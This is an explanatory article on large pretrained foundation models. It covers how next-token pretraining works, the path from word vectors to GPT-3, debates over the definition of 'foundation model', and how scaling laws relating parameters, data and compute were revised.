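# Large pretrained AI models as a class of research system: scale, general capabilities and safety

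## How pretraining works and how it reached GPT-3's scale in 2020

A large pretrained AI model is a neural network that a developer trains on a very broad collection of data, mostly text, and that the developer or other people then adapt to many uses. ChatGPT and most other current AI systems are built on such models, which have also been called foundation models since 2021. The class took its present shape in 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3. The company OpenAI had trained this network only to predict the next piece of a text, yet it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when a user described the task or showed it a few examples.

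### Predicting the next token

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Text enters it as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. The final layer produces the output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as these parameters and the code that uses them, with no store of documents. A large network can still memorise a good deal of its training text, and Brown and colleagues treat this as a hazard when testing one.

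Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The table below shows this for the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". The probability in the last row comes from university lecture slides by Waterloo NLP; the others are made up for illustration.

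| Text so far | Token that comes next | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The cat | sat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The cat sat | on | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The cat sat on | the | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The cat sat on the | mat | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. Had the sentence ended in "dog", to which the slides give a probability of 0.01, the last loss would have been 4.61. The loss over a whole text of N predictions is the average:

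loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token i | all tokens before i)

For the cat sentence it comes to 1.67. Researchers often report the exponential of this figure, called perplexity, which here is about 5.3. This means the model's predictions were on average about as uncertain as an even choice among five tokens. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an old test collection of English text, compared with 35.8 for its predecessor, GPT-2.

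The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Pretraining repeats this step a very large number of times. To write text with the finished model, a program randomly draws one token according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

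A model can only predict the next token well on varied text if its parameters capture a lot about that text, such as grammar and the fact that "Paris" follows "The capital of France is". Some web pages contain a sentence followed by its translation, or a question followed by its answer. OpenAI argued in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that a diverse enough collection of text includes natural demonstrations of many tasks, so training a model to predict the text also partly trains it on those tasks.

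### Unlabelled text and fine-tuning

Most earlier language systems learned from labelled data, which are examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. These datasets stayed small. In GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, the largest task had 392,000 training examples and the smallest had 2,500 (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Each new task needed a new dataset, and the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, argued that hand-built datasets could hardly keep growing at the pace that general systems would require. Computer vision had met the same limit. Researchers had long pretrained networks on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled pictures, but *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) notes that the cost of annotation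 limited the benefits.

Next-token prediction needs no human annotator, because the correct answer at each position is simply the next token in the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. Almost any text can therefore serve as training data. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, produces around 20 terabytes of text a month, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019).

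Pretraining still depends on human judgement in the choice of text. Raffel and colleagues found that most of the archive was gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates, and wrote rules to clean it. After cleaning, one month's crawl came to about 750 gigabytes. One rule removed any page containing a curly bracket, since those mostly signal computer code. Because of that rule, a model pretrained on the collection would have had very little code to learn from.

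A pretrained network predicts text, but a user may want it to do something else, such as sort reviews. Fine-tuning adapts the network by continuing its training from the pretrained parameters on labelled examples of that task. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper that introduced the first GPT, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues added a single layer that turns the network's final internal representation of the input into a probability for each label. Gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters, old and new. Three passes over the labelled examples were enough for most tasks. Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with pretraining. Starting from the pretrained model, anyone could reproduce any result in the BERT paper within an hour on one of Google's cloud AI processors.

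This is transfer learning, in which what a network learns on one task helps with another. It reduced the need for labeled data but did not eliminate it. Brown and colleagues wrote that each task usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. They also worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset could learn accidental patterns in it, and so score well on a benchmark while doing the underlying task badly.

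### From word vectors to 17 billion parameters

Self-supervision is older than large models. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained a simple network to predict words from their neighbours and kept only the list of numbers, or vector, that it had learned for each word. Words used in similar ways got similar vectors. Arithmetic on the vectors also captured relationships between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "queen". Learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words took less than a day.

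Other researchers fed these vectors into systems they had designed separately for each task. Only knowledge about single words transferred, and each word had the same vector in every sentence. In a follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) pointed out that combining "Air" with "Canada" does not give the meaning of "Air Canada".

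Networks that read whole sentences could represent words in context, but the leading ones, recurrent networks, processed text one position after another. Each step had to wait for the previous one, which wasted hardware built to do many calculations at once. The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the sequence of steps and relied on an operation called attention. For every token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get a score for each, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For all tokens together, with d the length of a key vector:

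Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Any token can therefore draw directly on any other, however far apart they are, and the hardware can compute all positions in parallel. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask hides all later tokens from each position, so one pass over a passage produces a training prediction at every position. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length. Vaswani and colleagues built the Transformer for translation, and their larger model beat the best earlier English–German systems after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors (GPUs).

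The first GPT combined the Transformer with next-token pretraining on about 7,000 unpublished books. After fine-tuning, it set new records on 9 of 12 language tasks. Google's BERT followed in October 2018. Its developers hid 15% of the tokens in a passage and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides. The smaller BERT had the same number of parameters as GPT and nearly the same architecture, yet averaged 79.6 on the GLUE tasks against GPT's 75.1. Devlin and colleagues credit the two-sided context, but BERT's training data may also have helped, since it included English Wikipedia and was several times larger than GPT's. Bommasani and colleagues say that pretrained language models were one specialty within language research before 2019, and that after BERT most other work in the field built on them.

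BERT's method suits filling in missing words and classifying text. A model that reads from left to right can also write, and OpenAI stayed with that design. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had more than ten times the parameters of GPT. OpenAI trained it on the text of 8 million web pages, found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. Without fine-tuning, it could translate, summarise and answer questions to some extent, but the results were often poor. It scored 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, then released larger versions in stages, ending with the complete one in November, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported.

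Building the next models was partly an engineering problem. Any model above roughly 1.3 billion parameters was too large for the memory of a single GPU, according to Microsoft's *Turing-NLG*, so developers had to split the model across several. *Megatron-LM* (2019) presented a simple way to do this and used 512 GPUs. Google's T5 (Raffel and colleagues) treated every task as turning one text into another. For example, given "translate English to German: That is good.", it should produce "Das ist gut." This let one model and one training procedure serve for translation, classification and summarising, though T5 still needed fine-tuning. In February 2020, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG as the largest language model yet published, and it remained the largest for about three months.

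| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters (largest version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | 2018 | about 110 million |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 340 million |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

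Bommasani and colleagues attribute this growth to better hardware, the Transformer architecture's ability to exploit it, and far more training data. By their figures, the speed and memory of GPUs rose about tenfold in four years. Parameter counts rose about 150-fold in roughly two years, between GPT and Turing-NLG. Better chips alone cannot explain this increase, and much of the rest must have come from developers using many more chips at once.

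### GPT-3

Brown and colleagues had seen results improve with each increase in model size, and they suspected that the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, which was weak in GPT-2, would improve too. To test this, they trained eight models with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" usually refers to the largest, which has 96 layers and more than thirteen times as many parameters as the next largest. All eight models use GPT-2's architecture with a modified attention pattern and can take in up to 2,048 tokens at a time.

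OpenAI trained each of the eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion English words by its rule of thumb. Differences in performance between them are therefore evidence about the effect of size, although OpenAI also adjusted settings such as the learning rate between models.

Filtered text from Common Crawl supplied 60% of GPT-3's training examples. The developers had started from 45 terabytes of compressed text, collected between 2016 and 2019, and kept 570 gigabytes. An enlarged version of GPT-2's web collection made up 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%. The developers used a source more often, relative to its size, if they judged its text to be better, so the model went through Wikipedia more than three times but saw less than half of the Common Crawl text.

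OpenAI's researchers also tried to remove passages from GPT-3's training data that appeared in the tests they planned to use. A bug in the filter left some in, and by the time they noticed, another training run would have cost too much. Instead, they estimated the effect on the scores and found it small for most tests.

Google had made BERT and T5 available for download, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's parameters. From June 2020 it let approved customers and some researchers send text to the model and receive text back over the internet, through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run a model of that size themselves, and the company could cut off people who misused the model, which it could not do once the model was public. The second reason is the weakest case for secrecy, since a company can both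 sell access to a model and publish it. Outside researchers could test how GPT-3 responded to prompts but could not examine its parameters. In September OpenAI also licensed the model to Microsoft, and by then, according to OpenAI (2020), tens of thousands of people and organisations had applied for access.

### Additions since 2020

GPT-3 as released in 2020 only continued text, and it was primitive by the standards of 2026. Developers now follow pretraining with post-training. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* explains that ChatGPT went through a second round of fine-tuning to narrow down its behavior. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) finds that capability gains come increasingly from work done after the initial training. Reasoning models generate many intermediate tokens before they answer, and the user usually does not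 see them. Training data now includes images, audio and video, and a request to a current model can contain pictures, files and descriptions of software tools for the model to use. Datasets have also grown. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the company's datasets in the trillions of tokens, and some of that data is synthetic.

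## What counts as a foundation model

The term "foundation model" came fifteen months after GPT-3, one of the models it describes. On 18 August 2021, Stanford University announced a research centre devoted to these models, with more than 175 researchers from over ten departments (Stanford HAI, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)*, 2021). In the centre's report, Bommasani and colleagues defined a foundation model as "any model that is trained on broad data" and that people can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks". They added that the training generally uses self-supervision at scale. Downstream tasks are the jobs a model ends up doing, such as sorting film reviews, as opposed to the prediction task it was trained on.

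### The parts of the definition

The term "broad data" has no numerical threshold. It includes a network trained on a large share of the web and excludes one trained on a few thousand labelled reviews, but it leaves a wide range of cases in between unclear.

Self-supervision is typical of foundation models but not required, since the definition says only that they are "generally" trained that way. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still lists it as one of three distinguishing features, alongside broad data and adaptability. McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, omit it because, in their view, the class depends on how a model can be used, not how it was trained. California's 2025 law on large AI developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California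 SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also omits it and defines a foundation model by its broad data set, a design aimed at "generality of output" and adaptability to many distinct tasks.

The definition therefore depends mostly on adaptability, which is an old idea. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025) points out that the Stanford definition essentially describes transfer learning. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the technology is not new but argue that its scale and scope are. They give no threshold for either, so whether a model qualifies is a matter of degree.

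*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that takes substantial data, computing power and expertise to develop but that others can reuse efficiently for many tasks. The researchers applied this definition by hand to 2,100 candidate systems and kept 1,629, all released by 2024.

### The choice of name

The Stanford group first considered existing terms. "Language model" was too narrow, because the group also had models of images, proteins and speech in mind. "Self-supervised model" described only the training objective. "Pretrained model", Bommasani and Liang write in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. "General-purpose model" captured the many uses but made the models sound finished, when someone still had to adapt them. After several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidates,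 including "platform model", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model", the group settled on "foundation model", because a foundation comes first and is unfinished on its own. They avoided "foundational" because it would have implied that the models supply fundamental principles, whereas a foundation can be shaky, as they thought the existing models were.

Large language models are a subset of foundation models. Generative AI overlaps with the class, and GPT-3 belongs to both. A network that can only produce pictures of faces is generative but not a foundation model, while BERT is a foundation model used mainly to classify text rather than generate it. "Frontier model" refers to the most advanced foundation models. The California law defines the term as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.

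A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product that contains a model. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell which parts of a product belong to the model. The paper therefore defines the model as whatever its creator treats as a self-contained unit. This excludes parts that the creator expects others to change, such as standing instructions or a search function.

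### Hard cases

BERT is the first example in the Stanford definition of a foundation model. But McDermott and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it normally needs fine-tuning for each task, and they include only models that can attempt any task in a domain without further training.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is also on the Stanford list. It learned to match pictures with their captions from image–text pairs on the internet. Users can apply it to many kinds of image recognition, though it does not generate text and is not a language model in the usual sense.

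Among protein models, ESM fits every part of the definition, while AlphaFold is a doubtful case. The ESM models learned by filling in hidden parts of a very large number of protein sequences, much as BERT did with English, and biologists adapt them to many prediction tasks. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold as a specialised system for predicting protein structures, and trained it mainly on structures that laboratories had already determined. DeepMind later fine-tuned it to predict whether mutations are harmful, so it is adaptable to some extent. AlphaFold would probably fail the California test, which depends on what the designers intended, but pass a looser one. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* accepts any model whose learned representation improves performance on a later task. The word vectors of 2013 would also meet that standard, which suggests it is too loose to identify a new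 class of model.

A distilled model, which is a small network trained to imitate a larger one, can count as a foundation model despite its size. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) treats the breadth of what a model has learned, and not its size alone, as the defining trait. A small model therefore counts if it imitates a large one across all kinds of text, but not if it copies only the large one's spam filtering. The cost-based definition gives a less certain answer, because it is unclear whether the small model's cost should include the money spent on the large one.

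Fine-tuned models can also be either foundation models or end products. OpenAI made Codex, a model for writing computer code, by training GPT-3 further, and Stanford HAI lists Codex itself as a foundation model. A version of BERT that can only label reviews as positive or negative, however, is an end product.

### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues describe two trends in the thirty years of development that led to foundation models. They call the first emergence, meaning that a system's behaviour comes from training rather than being explicitly written. Other researchers use the word differently, for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow. The second trend is homogenization, the spread of the same methods across many applications.

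| Period | What emerges from training | What becomes uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to perform the task | The learning algorithm, such as logistic regression |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features that predictions rely on | The network architecture, such as the convolutional network |
| Foundation models, from the end of 2018 | Functions such as learning a task from the prompt | The model itself, such as GPT-3 |

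In the 1990s, a program for recognising cats in photographs could learn which measurements of a picture indicated a cat, but an expert had to write the code that took those measurements from the pixels. After 2010, deep networks learned the measurements as well, though each team still trained its own network for its own task. With a foundation model, a team can start from a network that somebody else has trained and may not need to train anything itself.

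The last row of the table is the most open to question. OpenAI built GPT-3 partly to see whether the ability to learn from the prompt would grow with size, so Bommasani and colleagues go too far when they write that nobody anticipated this ability. Their evidence that different systems were coming to share the same models came mostly from language research, where almost all the leading systems of 2021 were adaptations of a few models such as BERT and T5. In other fields, researchers more often shared only the method, applying similar Transformers to speech, molecules and proteins but training separate models for each.

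Foundation models also differ in how they make predictions. McDermott and colleagues explain that some models of hospital records cannot take a prompt. These models generate many possible continuations of a patient's history, and the user estimates the risk of, say, a heart attack from how often one occurs. TabPFN, a model for tables of data, was trained on artificial datasets. A user gives it rows with known answers and one row without, and it predicts the missing answer.

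### The comparison with big science

Engineers usually decide what a machine should do before they build it, but the developers of a foundation model choose the data, architecture and training procedure, and find out much of what the model can do afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues called the models of 2021 "research prototypes" and "unfinished intermediate objects". By then, years after Google had built BERT, many researchers were studying what it had learned. Developers also find out much of what far stronger models can do after building them. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this was near the limit of what METR could measure without devising new tasks.

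Building and studying such a model also takes many kinds of specialist. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3, where one participant compared the effort to a large particle accelerator experiment. Separate teams have to run the training, maintain the computers, develop the algorithms and test the model for bias or misuse. Another participant said the model's improvement with size felt like "a law of physics or thermodynamics".

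The BigScience workshop explicitly modelled itself on the big science collaborations that measured the Higgs boson, sequenced the human genome and detected gravitational waves (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, *BigScience*, 2022). It used a French public supercomputer with close to 2,700 GPUs and split the work among 30 groups, whose subjects ranged from engineering to law. The project produced and publicly released BLOOM, a multilingual model about the size of GPT-3. More than 1,200 people registered, according to *BLOOM* (2022), though Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions from only 308 when they mapped where participants lived.

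*Benefits to the U.S. from Physicists Working at Accelerators Overseas* (2013) describes big science as work so expensive that it needs centralized national support and oversight, and puts the full cost of the Large Hadron Collider above $10 billion. Foundation models can be expensive too, but private companies paid for nearly all the well-known ones and decide what to do with them, though BLOOM was an exception. Bommasani and colleagues cited the collider and the Hubble telescope to argue that governments should fund computing for academic research on the models.

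Physicists who share a large facility exchange information fairly openly even when their groups compete, as *Designing for Reproducibility* (2019) reports from CERN, which runs the collider. AI companies, by contrast, have become less open. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers scored 40 out of 100 on average, down from 58 a year earlier, though some of the drop may come from new indicators and newly included companies. The subjects they disclosed least about included training data and the computing power used for training, whereas a physicist would expect to know comparable details about an experiment.

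A more basic difference is that a collider is an instrument for observing particles that exist whether or not anyone builds it, so a second experiment can check the first. Researchers who study a foundation model are studying something shaped by its builders' choices. Much language research in 2021 concerned BERT, which Bommasani and colleagues describe as a "somewhat arbitrary" model, and a finding about BERT need not hold for the next model. However, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of a published model, which nobody can do with a collider.

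### The 2021 objections and how they look now

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told the centre's first workshop that these models were "castles in the air". His written statement, *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021), is milder. He liked the core idea of training a big generic model and then fine-tuning it, which his own group had done with images in 2014. He objected to the suggestion that language models could be a template for all AI research. He argued that flexible intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that a network trained only on text lacks that grounding. He also thought the field habitually over-invests in its current paradigm, and that universities should pursue a range of approaches.

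Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2021) criticized the word "foundation" in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* They argued that a foundation should be something like an operating system, which programmers can build on because it works almost perfectly. GPT-3 was not that reliable. When they gave it a story in which a thirsty person adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it continued that the person drinks it and is now dead. They called the existing models "more like parlor tricks than genuine intelligence" and listed seven things a real foundation for AI would need, including a running model of the world, common sense, reasoning and a grasp of human values.

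Bommasani and Liang replied that "foundation" describes the role of a model in the systems built on it. They did not believe such models alone were the foundation of AI, which is the strongest reading of the name and one Malik had allowed the authors might not intend. On grounding, they pointed to CLIP and to MERLOT, a model trained on YouTube videos with transcribed speech. This only partly answers Malik, who was asking for interaction as well as perception, because a model trained on videos does not act on anything. They also suggested combining foundation models with slower, more deliberate methods of reasoning.

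Five years later, the claims about what the models could not do have held up poorly. Marcus and Davis proposed converting 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner as a simple test, and wrote that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database. Developers now connect models to software tools that can do both. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, written after Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, Marcus cited a study in which language models fell far short on problems of mathematical Olympiad level. In July 2026, the news agency AFP reported that AI systems from two Chinese companies had scored 100% at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It is not reasonable to describe such results, or 16-hour tasks, as "parlor tricks".

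The complaint about reliability has held up better. Marcus described in Fortune (2025) how Grok 3, then a new model, produced a confident account of an earthquake in Montana that had not happened. An operating system this unreliable would be unfit to build on. But unreliability alone does not show that a model cannot serve as a base, because developers can add checks, such as comparing its answers with documents.

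Malik's position is harder to judge. He wrote in 2021 that language models had shown their power only in "narrow" settings, and that is no longer true of work done on a computer. But Olympiad problems and METR's tasks provide little evidence about handling physical objects, so his argument about bodies and environments remains open for robotics. It is also hard to check whether the field has over-invested, since that depends on what researchers would have found elsewhere.

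Researchers kept the name "foundation model" and, as McDermott and colleagues note, have since applied it to many different kinds of model. In their view, the models that best show the key property of a foundation model today need no fine-tuning, which weakens the Stanford group's reason for rejecting "general-purpose model". The European Union's AI Act regulates much the same class as "general-purpose AI models".

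## Scale and the laws that relate it to a model's loss

The Stanford definition sets no threshold for the scale of a foundation model, but researchers can measure scale by the number of parameters in the network (N), the number of tokens it trains on (D), and the training compute (C), which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates one or more of these quantities to the loss. Scaling laws gave OpenAI a reason to expect that a model as large as GPT-3 would predict text better than its predecessors, and developers still use them to plan training runs.

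### Parameters, tokens and compute

For a Transformer, the three quantities are tied together:

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), derives the factor of six by counting operations. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations per parameter for each token. Gradient descent then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affected the loss, which takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six. The formula leaves out the operations that compare tokens with each other in the attention layers, which are a small share of the total unless the passages are very long.

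By this formula, GPT-3's training took about 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10^23 operations. A machine doing 10^15 operations a second would have needed ten years.

The formula also implies that, with a fixed compute budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. Much of the research on scaling laws has been about how developers should divide the budget between model size and training tokens.

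### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. These parameter counts exclude the embeddings, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The loss on text the models had not seen followed a power law in each of parameter count, dataset size and training compute.

| What grows | Condition | Fitted loss | Effect of a tenfold increase |
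|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Plenty of data | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% lower loss |
| Training tokens | A large model | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% lower loss |
| Compute | The best model size for the budget | (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050 | 11% lower loss |

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in scale multiplies the loss by the same factor. For compute, the factor is 10^−0.050, or 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would improve to 2.67 with ten times the compute and to 2.38 with a hundred times. Its perplexity would fall from about 20 to 14.5 and then to 10.8. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. The improvement is slow but was very regular, and the trend for compute held over eight orders of magnitude.

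The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers.

The paper also recommended putting most additional compute into model size, because larger models learned more from each token. N should grow as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, so ten times the compute would go to a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 was consistent with this advice, with 1.7 training tokens per parameter. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the advice left early language models under-trained.

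### The revision of 2022

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. This team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula in which parameters and data appear together:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

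For GPT-3 the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. The shortage of data added about four times as much to the loss as the shortage of parameters, so a smaller model trained on more text would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. Because the exponents α and β are close to each other, the two terms shrink at similar rates, and it is best to increase N and D in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model and the training text should each be about three times as large.

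The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the compute formula gives C = 120N². With GPT-3's compute, N is the square root of 3.15 × 10^23 / 120, or about 51 billion parameters.

| | GPT-3 as trained | Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 51 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.02 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited parameters | 0.06 | 0.09 |
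| Extra loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.96 |

Even a gain of 0.04 represents a lot of compute. By the same formula, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% of the operations.

DeepMind tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took roughly the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 60% for Gopher.

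The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the compute used for training. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so a developer that expects heavy use may train one far beyond that ratio. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

The constants are less reliable than the general advice. They imply that an even smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, would be best for GPT-3's budget, but its predicted loss is less than 0.01 lower. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that the formula often fits measured losses significantly worse than a small neural network trained to predict them. They consider the formula useful for finding the best way to divide a budget but think it lacks a strong theoretical basis.

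Including a floor also changes long-range forecasts. The 2020 formulas have none, although the paper that introduced them said the loss would eventually have to level off. From a starting loss of 1.96, ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.75 under the 2020 law but only to 1.88 under the 2022 formula. Leaving out the floor can also make a fitted exponent less than half its correct value, according to Barkeshli and colleagues.

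### Why the two studies disagreed

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) traced the disagreement to three choices in the earlier work that distorted the results most for small models.

Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out when they counted a model's size. They also left out the computation in the final layer, which converts the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One of their small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, has about 0.4 million parameters without the embedding table and 6.8 million with it. For a model of GPT-2's size, the table adds only about 5%. Between these two models, size grows 3,750-fold without the embeddings and 228-fold with them, so a trend in model size looks much steeper when the embeddings are left out.

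Another was the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. The 2020 study used 3,000 steps of warm-up for models of all sizes. This took up too much of the run for small models that should train only briefly, and it made short training look worse than it was. The study also used the same batch size, about half a million tokens, for most of its models, although small models do better with other settings. After correcting all three choices, Porian and colleagues got results close to Hoffmann's.

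Experiments on large models are expensive, so developers want to learn from small ones. Some researchers had concluded that laws fitted to models below about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues attributed this mainly to poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted a law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. They got a rough law with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256.

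Small models need this effort because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Such a search is practical because the smallest models train in under an hour on a single GPU.

In these experiments, counting the embeddings or leaving them out made little difference, which seems to conflict with the explanation of the 2020 results. Barkeshli and colleagues, however, reproduced the gap between the two laws in two-layer Transformers by changing whether they counted the embeddings. Thorough tuning may make this choice matter less. Even with good tuning, small errors in a fitted law grow with extrapolation, so Lourie and colleagues recommend using small models to compare how well designs scale and being careful with exact forecasts for a much larger model.

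### Progress that does not come from scale

A scaling law describes how a model's loss changes when a developer increases the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D, and keeps the method the same. Since 2020, developers have also changed the method, the data and the training that follows pretraining.

As methods improve, a model needs less compute to reach the same result, which researchers describe as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Models released several years apart are hard to compare because the leading models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues used a statistical method to place models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models never tested on the same benchmark. They then combined the scores with estimates of training compute. Epoch AI, a research group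 that tracks trends in AI, reports their result as a roughly sixfold fall each year in the training compute needed for the same capability. At that rate, a result that took 10^24 operations would take about 3 × 10^22 two years later.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier figure of about threefold a year, based on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Its own estimate for 2023–2025, which includes post-training, is 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that this estimate depends mostly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less compute without being very efficient themselves. This is a good reason not to treat the higher figures as the general rate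 of progress.

Better methods are also hard to separate from scale, because some improvements help substantially only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves about 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A real example is the Transformer, whose advantage over the recurrent networks it replaced grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That paper also counts the switch from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's as algorithmic progress.

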